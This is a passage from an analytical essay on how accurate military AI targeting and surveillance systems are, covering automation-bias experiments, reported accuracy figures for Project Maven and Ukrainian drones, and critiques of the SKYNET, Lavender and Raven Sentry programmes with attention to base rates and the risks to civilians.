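More labels help if the mistakes in them are random, because random mistakes partly average out over a large training set, but not if the analysts repeat the same mistake, such as treating every man who drives to a certain farm as a member of the group. People from the area could correct some of these mistakes, although they may be afraid to take part or have enemies of their own. The most reliable labels would come from later investigations that establish who someone was, but these are slow and cover few people.

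## Experiments on people who check the machine's identifications

The usual answer to machine error is to have a person approve each target. This makes the approved list more accurate only if the reviewer is more likely to reject the software's mistakes than its correct identifications. Researchers have found signs of two opposite habits that interfere with this judgment. One is automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. The other is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

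### A robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 2024). In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images in turn for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said that it could be wrong, but not that its opinions were random. It disagreed half the time, whether or not the participant was right.

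When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. However, people who changed their answer had been less sure of it at first, and people were more reluctant to give up "civilian" than "enemy".

In the laboratory, people alone were right 72% of the time and the robot 50%. The robot's advice lowered people's accuracy to about 63%, since they almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed.

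The task tested memory for a symbol, not recognition of a person, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that it doesn't resemble military procedure. Participants also got no feedback that might have shown them the robot was unreliable. The study is good evidence that people defer to a machine when they are unsure and can't check its answer. An analyst who can replay footage may do better, though the footage won't always show whether a man on a road is a fighter.

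### Aircraft in nine countries and at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, then usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

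People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated rate of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a modest amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI.

But some of the advice was right, so the curve shows who was swayed without showing whether they were misled. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had a decent reason to take advice.

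Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets got 77% correct in practice, compared with 52% for the civilians. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the question, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. Training may explain the difference, but so might the qualities that got the cadets into West Point.

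The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That result looks doubtful. The paper describes these as rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but it counts 516 for the cadets, almost exactly the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, 44% with an AI adviser). If the count includes rounds where the AI agreed, then in many of the "rejections" cadets were keeping a right answer that the AI had just confirmed.

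Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). In the experiment, this description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues nonetheless treat the cadets' response as well-placed trust, which it normally would be. Similarly, when an army moves a system to a new country, reviewers could trust it because they know it passed its tests, even though those tests were done somewhere else.

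### Soldiers and targeting software

The study closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision support system, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially when collateral damage would be high. Giving participants more detailed information removed this difference. The team found no automation bias.

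This is evidence that soldiers don't automatically approve the software's identifications, at least in an experiment. But the experiment measured willingness to approve, not whether anyone caught a misidentification. A reviewer who distrusts the software in general rejects its correct identifications along with its mistakes. And if explanations make people more willing to approve, they will approve more of the correct identifications but also more of the mistakes.

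*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian experiment in which 81 military cadets played a gunner covering a patrol. Each watched 12 short films in which a stranger produced either a weapon or a harmless object (a camera or phone). Some films had labels in the style of recognition software, either correct or incorrect, and others had none. The right decision was to shoot only if the stranger held a weapon.

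| Footage | Correct labels | No labels | Incorrect labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear (54 cadets) | 78.6% right | 78.2% right | 75.9% right |
| Blurred (27 cadets) | 69.4% right | 66.7% right | 72.2% right |

None of the differences between labels was statistically significant. The blurred test was small enough to miss a ten-point difference, so labels may still have an effect when the view is poor, which is when they should matter most.

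More disturbingly, the cadets themselves often misjudged a stranger holding an unusually shaped camera. In the paper's model, when the labels were incorrect and the stranger wore military clothing, cadets decided correctly 94% of the time if he held a rifle and 32% if he held that camera. Blurring the film lowered the second figure to 20%. Across all the clear films, about 31% of the cadets' shots were at someone without a weapon. (The paper's text describes the underlying chart the other way round, as a sign that cadets hesitated to fire, but that doesn't fit its own estimates of over 90% correct decisions when the stranger was armed.) Cadets mostly felt sure of their decisions, even when they were wrong.

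### Why errors get past the reviewer

Kahn and colleagues cite a review finding that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. After 200 correct identifications, checking the next one feels like wasted effort. Adding reviewers may help less than expected. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know* describes an experiment in which flight crews given wrong automated cues followed them more often than crews with a paper checklist did, and talked less with one another before deciding.

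The effect of time pressure is harder to isolate. In the nine-country experiment, people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds could combine less time with a worse view. A reviewer with a few seconds and a bad image has little to go on besides the machine's identification. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a laboratory study of shape recognition, found that people sought automated help more often on difficult tasks and were more influenced by it.

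Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, kept 36 trained US military personnel awake for about 24 hours while they searched sonar images of the seabed for threats. Software circled possible targets, sometimes wrongly. Detection accuracy with the circles held steady through the night, but the operators' confidence ratings became worse at distinguishing real finds from false alarms. This matters if a commander relies on how sure an operator claims to be.

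The last problem is missing information, which more rest or time won't fix. The hardest aircraft rounds hid one of the three identifying features completely, so nobody could verify the advice by looking. Kahn and colleagues sensibly excluded those rounds when they measured errors, but an army can't exclude such cases. If the software flags a man because he is carrying something long, a reviewer watching the same thermal clip will also see a man carrying something long, so their agreement adds very little evidence. A patrol's report or a record that the building is a clinic could add a good deal, provided it doesn't come from the same footage.

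Reviewers also see only what the software selects. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that machine-made target lists can narrow the decision so far that reviewers hardly see other targets or the option of not striking.

### People alone, the machine alone, and both together

None of this shows that people would do better without the machine. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. A useful experiment would therefore compare people alone, the machine alone, and the two together. None of the military experiments above does this. The robot's opinions were random, researchers chose when the aircraft advice and film labels would be wrong, and the accuracy of the sonar software is secret. Smith and colleagues found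 that alert operators did no better with the software than without it. They didn't test tired operators without it, though tired operators might have gained the most from it.

In a civilian example from sleep medicine, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared how well experts, an AI model, and experts working with the model marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. The model alone did much better than the average expert alone, and experts did significantly better with the model than without it. But the model had been trained on data similar to the test data, an advantage that target recognition software loses when it is used in a new place.

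Some invented figures show what the combination depends on. In the earlier example, 500 of 100,000 people are fighters, and the software flags 90% of fighters and 1% of civilians. Suppose an analyst working alone would flag 80% of fighters and 2% of civilians.

| Who decides | Fighters approved | Civilians approved | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software alone | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| Analyst alone | 400 | 1,990 | 17% |
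| Both, with unrelated errors | 360 | 20 | 95% |
| Both, but half the flagged civilians also fool the analyst | 360 | 498 | 42% |
| Both, but the analyst approves 95% of all flags | 428 | 945 | 31% |
| Both, but the analyst rejects half of all flags at random | 225 | 498 | 31% |

Review can work extremely well. In the third row, a mediocre analyst removes 98% of the software's false alarms. But that result depends on the analyst judging flagged civilians as accurately as other civilians, and flagged civilians are the ones who look like fighters. The fourth row is probably more accurate when the analyst and the software work from the same images.

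The last two rows show an analyst with automation bias and one with algorithm aversion. Both have the same precision as the software alone, because neither is telling fighters from civilians. Aversion does halve the number of civilians approved as targets, but an army could get a similar reduction by attacking half as often.

So review adds protection when the reviewer knows something the software doesn't, has time to use that knowledge and is free to reject the software's answer. People often also suggest asking reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the machine's, and Holbrook and colleagues recommend testing a period of deliberation beforehand. Committing first may help, but it can't be enough, because participants in the Holbrook study had already committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, and most of them still changed it when the robot disagreed.

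The machine can also check the person's work, particularly when the job is to find civilians near a target. The sensible rule then is to count anyone either of them detects. One of the best pedestrian detectors in the street-camera tests missed 26% of children. If a tired analyst missed 20% for unrelated reasons, the two together would miss about 5%. If the analyst caught none of the children the software missed, for instance because a wall hid them from the camera, the two together would do no better than the software alone.

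## Accuracy figures from military trials and field use

Armies know much more about the accuracy of their software than they publish. The public figures come mostly from one American general's remarks, a reporter's interviews, and statements by officials and manufacturers. Nearly all of them concern vehicles, ships, missiles or people in general, not irregular fighters, and they usually come without details of the tests.

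### Missiles from a new angle

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a trial of an experimental recognition program. It did well when its sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. Engineers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson put its accuracy on the new data at "maybe about 25 percent", while the program's confidence in its answers was 90%.

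If the system's average confidence was 90%, a user would have expected 10 errors in 100 answers but got about 75. Discarding low-confidence answers would probably not have helped much, because many of the wrong answers must have had high confidence scores. Simpson found the misplaced confidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and blamed the training data.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, which is more than the "subtle tweak" Defense One describes, so the trial can't show which change caused the poor result. The angle could account for much of it, given that Shaya's radar networks averaged 39% when the nearest training angle was 30° away. Another possible explanation is that the program had learned to report one missile per image while the testers counted every missile, in which case it would have scored badly on groups even if it recognised missiles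 perfectly well. Defense One doesn't report the number of images, the score under the original conditions or the number of false alarms.

Later accounts make the result sound broader than it was. In 2026, Air Force Times wrote that the program had scored about 25% "in real conditions". Simpson had described a switch from one set of sensor data to another, which demonstrates brittleness well but doesn't measure performance in war.

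Software for detecting people failed in a similar way. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts how a DARPA team spent several days training software to detect US Marines as they walked around. Eight Marines then tried to reach the sensor undetected by moving or covering themselves in ways that the training data didn't include, and all eight succeeded. A game with eight people can't establish a miss rate, but it shows that a person detector can fail completely outside its training data. Civilians don't always walk upright, so a farmer bent under a load of firewood might also go undetected.

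### Maven in the desert, the jungle and the snow

Most of the public figures on Project Maven trace back to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, whose book *Project Maven* came out in 2026. The table lists them.

| Setting | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Somalia, early algorithms | More than half of detections wrong |
| Afghanistan | 70% success |
| Philippines | 30% or lower |
| Ukraine, before retraining | Detection scores of 10% to 30% |
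| Tests reported in 2024 | About 60% correct, against 84% for human analysts |
| Ukraine, long after deployment | Ten incorrect detections per square kilometre |

These results come from different years and different versions of the software, and probably from different scoring rules, so they don't show a trend.

*The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), The Economist's review of the book, gives the Afghan figure and attributes the drop in the Philippines to people walking in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that the objects were different too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the background from that of unfamiliar objects. The radar experiments were designed to separate these effects.

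In Ukraine, the algorithms couldn't recognise objects in the snow. They also had trouble with tanks, and couldn't tell which ones had lost their turrets. This made them useless for assessing damage after a strike. An army that mistakes a wreck for a working tank may attack it again, needlessly endangering anyone nearby. The Americans gathered new satellite images, including some of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the suppliers retrain the algorithms. Detection scores began to recover, although Manson doesn't say how far.

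Retraining worked to some extent in a real war, but it took time and depended on the enemy travelling in a long column of marked military vehicles. Developers are unlikely to get similar training images of irregular fighters.

*Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. On these figures, the software made two and a half times as many errors as the analysts. A gap that large is very unlikely to be luck if the test used 100 objects, but it could be if the test used only 20. Bloomberg also put Maven's accuracy below 30% in poor conditions such as snow.

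It is also unclear how reliable the 84% figure is. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy partly because it had no human baseline. The team also argued that the comparison was unfair because algorithms can search far more territory than people can and then pass on what they find for checking. That is a good argument for using the software as a first filter, but it only helps the people whom the filter wrongly picks out if the checking is good.

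The way the programme chose its algorithms could also have inflated their scores. According to The Economist's review, the programme narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Choosing algorithms by their test scores favours some that were merely lucky. In an extreme case, if all 1,500 were equally good and each was right half the time, the best would still get about 66 out of 100 test images right by chance. Retesting the chosen algorithms on new images would remove this effect.

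*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the 18th Airborne Corps, describes soldiers who noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop. This safeguard works better against false detections than missed targets, because an operator can see when the software has drawn a box around a rock but may not know that it has missed a tank. Probasco also mentions that the programme hired a company to test the algorithms continuously, so much better figures than these very likely exist in classified files.

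### Ten mistakes per square kilometre

The Economist's review reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed long after it went into use in Ukraine. This is probably the most useful Maven figure, because it measures false alarms instead of successes.

Ten false detections per square kilometre is also five times the rate in the earlier invented example, where 100 real targets were spread over 100 square kilometres and the system had a precision of 31%. At the higher rate, the 90 correct detections in that example would come with about 1,000 false ones, and precision would be about 8%.

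People evidently discarded most of the false detections. At ten per square kilometre, an area of 1,000 square kilometres would produce 10,000 of them. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, says that with Maven's help the corps passed Ukraine 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day. None of these accounts gives the number of mistakes among the 267.

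Even this figure depends on whether repeated errors count separately. If satellites photograph the same field every day, a rock that looks like a vehicle might count once or every time. The total also doesn't show how many of the ten are rocks and how many are family cars misidentified as military vehicles.

### The shepherd

The most favourable case for Maven is a test of how quickly it could detect a civilian, described in The Economist's review. American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd, 40 seconds after he had walked into view. When the military tested Maven on the same video, the software detected him in less than a second.

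The detection time comes from one clip, and people tend to recount the clips in which the software worked. In Afghanistan in 2018, it had labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings, so the detection time means little without a false alarm rate.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what the software is used for. When it is used to detect civilians who wander into a strike, mistaking a tree for a person causes a short delay while someone checks. The same mistake could start an attack if the software is being used to find fighters. Even a detector that gives fairly frequent false alarms might therefore be well worth having as a last check for civilians before a strike.

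Maven also detected only that a person was present, and the analyst had to judge that the man was a shepherd. In Somalia, an early algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes during a raid whom the human screeners had missed. It would presumably have marked a gunman and a frightened neighbour in the same way.

### Maven in 2026

More recent official figures mostly measure speed and volume. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the software helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, a published book excerpt, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image recognition in 2023, says computer vision raised the number of targets American forces could hit in a day from fewer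 than 100 to 1,000, and language models raised it to 5,000.

A small error rate matters more as the pace of targeting rises. If 2% of approved targets are wrong, approving 100 targets a day produces two mistakes, and approving 5,000 produces 100 mistakes. Keeping mistakes to two a day at 5,000 targets would require an error rate of 0.04%.

Other official figures also measure speed or volume rather than accuracy. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that analysts got through 40% more imagery in a year with the software's help. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, the agency judges its year by how fast its models run, and the delay had improved by 80%. The agency does claim "high accuracy" on its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, but for telling objects from non-objects, which is much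 easier than telling a military lorry from a civilian one.

Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the NGA, argues in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that the technology is mature and that institutions are holding it back. The argument rests on two uses, spotting changes across wide areas and tracking objects over time. Both can tolerate mistakes that an analyst will catch. Pierson's requirements for targeting are stricter. The models need to be validated across sensors, conditions and time, and their labels need to be updated as the enemy modifies its equipment. The Philippine and Ukrainian results show why these requirements are reasonable.

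Maven's developers also adapted its algorithms for drones meant to defend Taiwan. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson says that target recognition has not been successful on these drones, although the software sometimes recognised Chinese destroyers in demonstrations. One problem was that sea spray on a drone boat's lens could make the algorithm lose track of a ship, Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*.

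Military officials told Manson that they would accept more risk at sea, where a miss hits water, than in a city. The argument depends on civilian ships having left the area. If nine out of ten vessels in a declared war zone are hostile, a weapon that picked among them at random would be right 90% of the time. That accuracy would come from the high share of hostile vessels, not from the recognition software, and a fishing crew that never heard the warning to leave would still be at risk.

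### Hit rates in Ukraine

Ukraine has much more experience with AI-guided drones, but its best-known figures measure successful engagements rather than recognition accuracy. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Drones without it need a stable link to a skilled operator, and Russian jamming often breaks that link.

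This is a large military gain, but it shows how often drones reached their targets, not how often those targets were correctly identified. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones of this type still needed people to distinguish targets.

A better hit rate also makes a human misidentification more dangerous. Suppose operators mistakenly aim 5 out of every 100 drones at civilian vehicles. Those five drones would hit fewer than one vehicle on average at a hit rate of 15%, and nearly four at 75%.

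The success rates came from a small part of the drone fleet. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that AI-guided drones made up about 0.5% of Ukraine's drone purchases before a planned rise to at least half in 2025. Early users may have been unusually skilled or have picked easier targets, so the rates might have fallen with wider use. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that the drones still couldn't reliably hit moving targets.

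CSIS says that the distance at which drones recognise targets grew from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. These figures are of little use without an error rate.

By 2026, some long-range drones were using target recognition during the attack itself. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) quotes Ukraine's defence ministry as saying that software analyses live video to identify military equipment in the final approach. The Hornet drone can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. Janes (2026), a defence publisher, reported in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of their strikes used AI guidance and targeting, but these figures do not measure accuracy.

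Another 2026 figure comes from Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*, which reports that a new interceptor "automated 95%" of an engagement with a Russian attack drone. This is the share of the work the machine did in one combat trial, not its success rate.

Every Ukrainian drone company interviewed for the Air Force Times article said that it leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator, and one said this was to protect civilians. How well this protects civilians depends on when the operator decides. If the operator approves the strike when the drone is a kilometre from the target and jamming then cuts the link, the operator can't call the drone back if a bus pulls up.

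### What "30%" could mean

The early Maven algorithms analysed each video frame separately, so the boxes around objects flickered on and off. Suppose ten lorries cross the view, each visible in 100 frames, and such an algorithm boxes each lorry in 30 of those frames. It also draws 700 boxes around other things.

| Way of scoring | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Share of lorry appearances detected | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |
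| Share of lorries detected at least once | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Share of boxes that contain a lorry | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |

An official could truthfully describe this algorithm as 30% or 100% successful. The first score (detection rate) and the last (precision) are both 30% only by coincidence. If the algorithm drew no false boxes, precision would rise to 100% and the other two scores would stay the same.

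This ambiguity matters most for civilians. Of the Maven figures, only the early Somali result and the ten mistakes per square kilometre clearly measure false detections, and neither distinguishes civilians or their property mistaken for targets from trees and rocks mistaken for targets. Calculating an error rate for civilians would also require the number of civilians and civilian objects the software examined, which none of the accounts gives.

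The fall from 70% to 30% in the Philippines could therefore have made the software either safer or more dangerous for the people there. If it failed to detect people and vehicles against the jungle, it would have missed fighters and civilians alike. If it misclassified undergrowth as people or vehicles, or local cars as military ones, it would have produced more false targets. Manson's comment that the algorithms "couldn't recognize anything" suggests that they mostly missed things, but it doesn't give a false alarm rate.

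## Insider accounts of systems that look for irregular fighters

Project Maven looks for things visible on camera. Other systems try to infer from behaviour who belongs to an armed group, and armies publish even less about these. Public knowledge of them comes mainly from leaked slides, anonymous interviews and articles by officers who worked on them. Insiders can describe how people used a system, but they rarely have the data to show how often it was wrong.

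### Seven phones in Pakistan

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces slides from June 2012 in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) describes a search for al-Qaeda couriers. The agency had attributed seven phones to known couriers and wanted to find other phones in Pakistan with similar patterns of use. It worked from metadata, which records a phone's calls and locations but not what anyone said. The software reduced each phone's records to 80 features. One was the number of cell towers the phone had connected to, which was useful because the couriers travelled more than most people. Ars Technica's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016) adds that SKYNET flagged people who turned off their phones or swapped SIM cards, treating both as attempts to avoid surveillance.

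To test the software, the engineers trained it on six of the seven phones and a large random sample of Pakistani phones, then checked how highly it scored the seventh. They repeated this with each phone left out in turn. With the threshold set to miss half the couriers, the false alarm rate was 0.18%. Adding more training examples lowered it to 0.008%.

The agency was scoring about 55 million phones, so even these low rates would produce many false alarms, about 99,000 at 0.18% and about 4,400 at 0.008%. The slides don't include an estimate of the number of couriers, so the table shows the results of Bayes' rule for three guesses.

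| Couriers' phones (assumed) | Couriers' phones flagged | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

Even at the lower false alarm rate, most flags would be wrong unless al-Qaeda's couriers had about 8,800 phones, which seems far too many for a secretive network.

The agency didn't have to act on every flag, though, and could start with the highest scores. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already "tasked", meaning the agency had chosen them for surveillance. A random selection of 500 would have included fewer than one tasked phone on average. So the software was much better than chance at finding phones that interested analysts, and may have been a reasonable way to decide which phones to examine next. But analysts had tasked those 21 phones because they suspected the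 owners, which doesn't show that the owners were couriers, and the status of the other 479 is unknown.

The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, an Al Jazeera reporter. The slide lists him as a member of a terrorist group and gives his number in a US government database of suspected terrorists, so officials evidently suspected him already. A reporter who covers militants has to travel to where they are and talk to people who know them, so Zaidan's job alone could have made his phone records look like a courier's.

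Patrick Ball, a statistician who directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" in an interview with Ars Technica (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2016). According to Popular Science, such techniques are reliable only when trained on a great many examples, and seven is very few. If the threshold caught four of the seven phones, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 18% to 90%.

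The slides also don't show whether the random phones used for testing were different from those used for training. The software was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can largely memorise its training examples. Testing it on phones it had already been trained to treat as harmless would make the false alarm rate look too low.

The agency chose the extra training examples partly for the behaviour that the software was supposed to identify. It searched its intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers in them and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. A long-distance lorry driver whose number appeared in such a report could therefore have been used as an example of a courier.

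No public evidence links SKYNET to a particular strike. The World Socialist Web Site asserts that some American drone strikes relied on programs like it, and quotes Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA and the CIA, who said "We kill people based on metadata." But Hayden was speaking generally, and the slides don't mention strikes and label their results preliminary. An agency looking for couriers may also prefer to follow them to their leaders. Ars Technica's headline about thousands of innocent people therefore goes well beyond what the documents show.

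### Lavender and the army's denial

For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. The officers, who say they used the Israeli system Lavender, described strikes and said that in the first weeks the army relied almost completely on the system to find members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. Lavender gave nearly all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people.

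Lavender learned from data on known operatives and looked for the same features in everyone else. The published examples of such features come from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The book describes a machine of this kind but does not name Lavender. Its examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often.

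According to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand about two weeks into the war. They judged about 90% to be correct, and the army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. One senior officer, "B.", said he spent about 20 seconds on each target confirming that it was a man.

The Israeli military rejects this account. It told the Guardian in a statement that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict who is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

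The first part of that denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained. In it, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that ranks people by how closely they resemble known militants, and said officers then set a threshold. He said it had helped find Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. The lecture is good evidence that the army had such a tool, but it doesn't show whether officers skipped the independent examination in 2023.

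Later reporting has added witnesses. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) present their film about the bombing of Gaza. The film includes 24 military and intelligence insiders, according to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026). So many witnesses make it less likely that a few disgruntled officers invented the story. But they are anonymous, Abraham worked on both investigations, and some of the original six may be among the 24. Human Rights Watch (2024) separately found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but only the army's own records could confirm an error rate.

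### What the 90% measured

The 90% figure is a precision: the share of marked people whom the checkers judged to be correctly identified. That makes it more informative than most of the Maven figures. If taken at face value, it means about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked wrongly, a false alarm rate of about 0.16% among Gaza's other residents.

SKYNET's first test gave nearly the same false alarm rate, 0.18%, but if there were fewer than 2,000 couriers' phones, less than 1% of the phones it flagged would have belonged to couriers. The main difference is the base rate. Armed groups had tens of thousands of members in a territory of 2.3 million people, while couriers were a tiny fraction of Pakistan's phone users.

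Sampling error makes the 90% figure only slightly uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to 93%. The checkers' definition of an error matters more. They reportedly checked whether each person had an "affiliation with Hamas", while B. took the remaining 10% to be people outside its military wing. These standards differ because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and civil defence workers, who are normally civilians. If the checkers counted such workers as correctly identified, more than 10% of the marked people were civilians.

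The sample also covered only one period. B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores. At times it also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the machine then produced "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, infers from the 10% figure that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians. Applying 10% to all 37,000 people could well understate the errors, because people below the original threshold are less likely to be militants. For example, if 20,000 people were above that threshold and 90% of them were militants, but only 60% of the 17,000 added later were, Lavender would have misidentified 8,800 people, or 24%.

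Errors also arise when a phone passes to a new user. Abraham quotes B. as saying that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", whom the army then bombed at home with his family. Checking whether the original owner belonged to Hamas wouldn't reveal this error, and neither would confirming that the person using the phone was male, since the new users B. describes are also male.

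One officer defended the practice by saying that an army at war has no time to investigate every junior militant. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief can distort a soldier's judgement, but the software also depended on human judgement, through the labels people assigned.

### Raven Sentry and the forecasting of attacks

As troops left Afghanistan and their sources of information dwindled, analysts and Silicon Valley engineers built Raven Sentry, software to warn of insurgent attacks on provincial and district centres. It forecast where attacks would happen but did not judge who was an insurgent. Spahr (2024), who was chief of staff of the intelligence directorate at the American-led headquarters in Kabul, gives a participant's account in *Raven Sentry*.

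The software used only unclassified data, so that engineers without security clearance could work on it and the Afghans could see the results. It learned from three databases of past attacks and monitored 17 commercial sources of geographic data, along with news and other open reports. It looked for unusual activity, such as movement along old infiltration routes, in squares one kilometre across. The estimated risk rose in conditions that had favoured past attacks, including temperatures above 4°C, a dim moon and no rain. Afghan partners also pointed out warning signs that American analysts hadn't recognised.

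In October 2020, the analysts judged that the system had reached "approximately 70 percent accuracy". Spahr doesn't define accuracy, which could mean the share of warnings followed by an attack or the share of attacks preceded by a warning. In testing, the software's warnings matched more than 41 attacks in five violent provinces, usually with over 48 hours' notice. The team deliberately accepted some false alarms, as doctors do in cancer screening, but Spahr doesn't report how many there were.

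A longer warning period also makes a warning more likely to be right by chance. One example warning covered Jalalabad from 1 to 12 July. If attacks on a town came at random, averaging one a month, a warning for any 12-day period would be right about 33% of the time. At three attacks a month, it would be right 70% of the time. Judging Raven Sentry's 70% would require comparing it with a simple forecast based on how often insurgents had attacked each place before.

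Forecasting an attack is easier to check than classifying a person, because within days the attack either happens or it doesn't. However, a warning that brings in more troops may deter the attack and so look like a false alarm. A false alarm also does less harm if the only response is to send a reconnaissance aircraft. Spahr's team treated warnings as raw reports that needed support from other intelligence.

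A warning about an area becomes dangerous when someone treats it as evidence about the people there. Suppose the software correctly warns of an attack on a district of 20,000 people, and 40 of them are preparing it. A resident chosen at random still has only a 0.2% chance of being an attacker. Spahr writes that the forecasts helped operators focus strike platforms as well as surveillance, so an armed aircraft might arrive over the district with a crew already expecting to find insurgents.

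### Labels that begin as suspicion

Raven Sentry's labels were past attacks, and the main gap in them was attacks the press hadn't reported. SKYNET and Lavender needed labels for people, which came from what intelligence agencies already believed about them.

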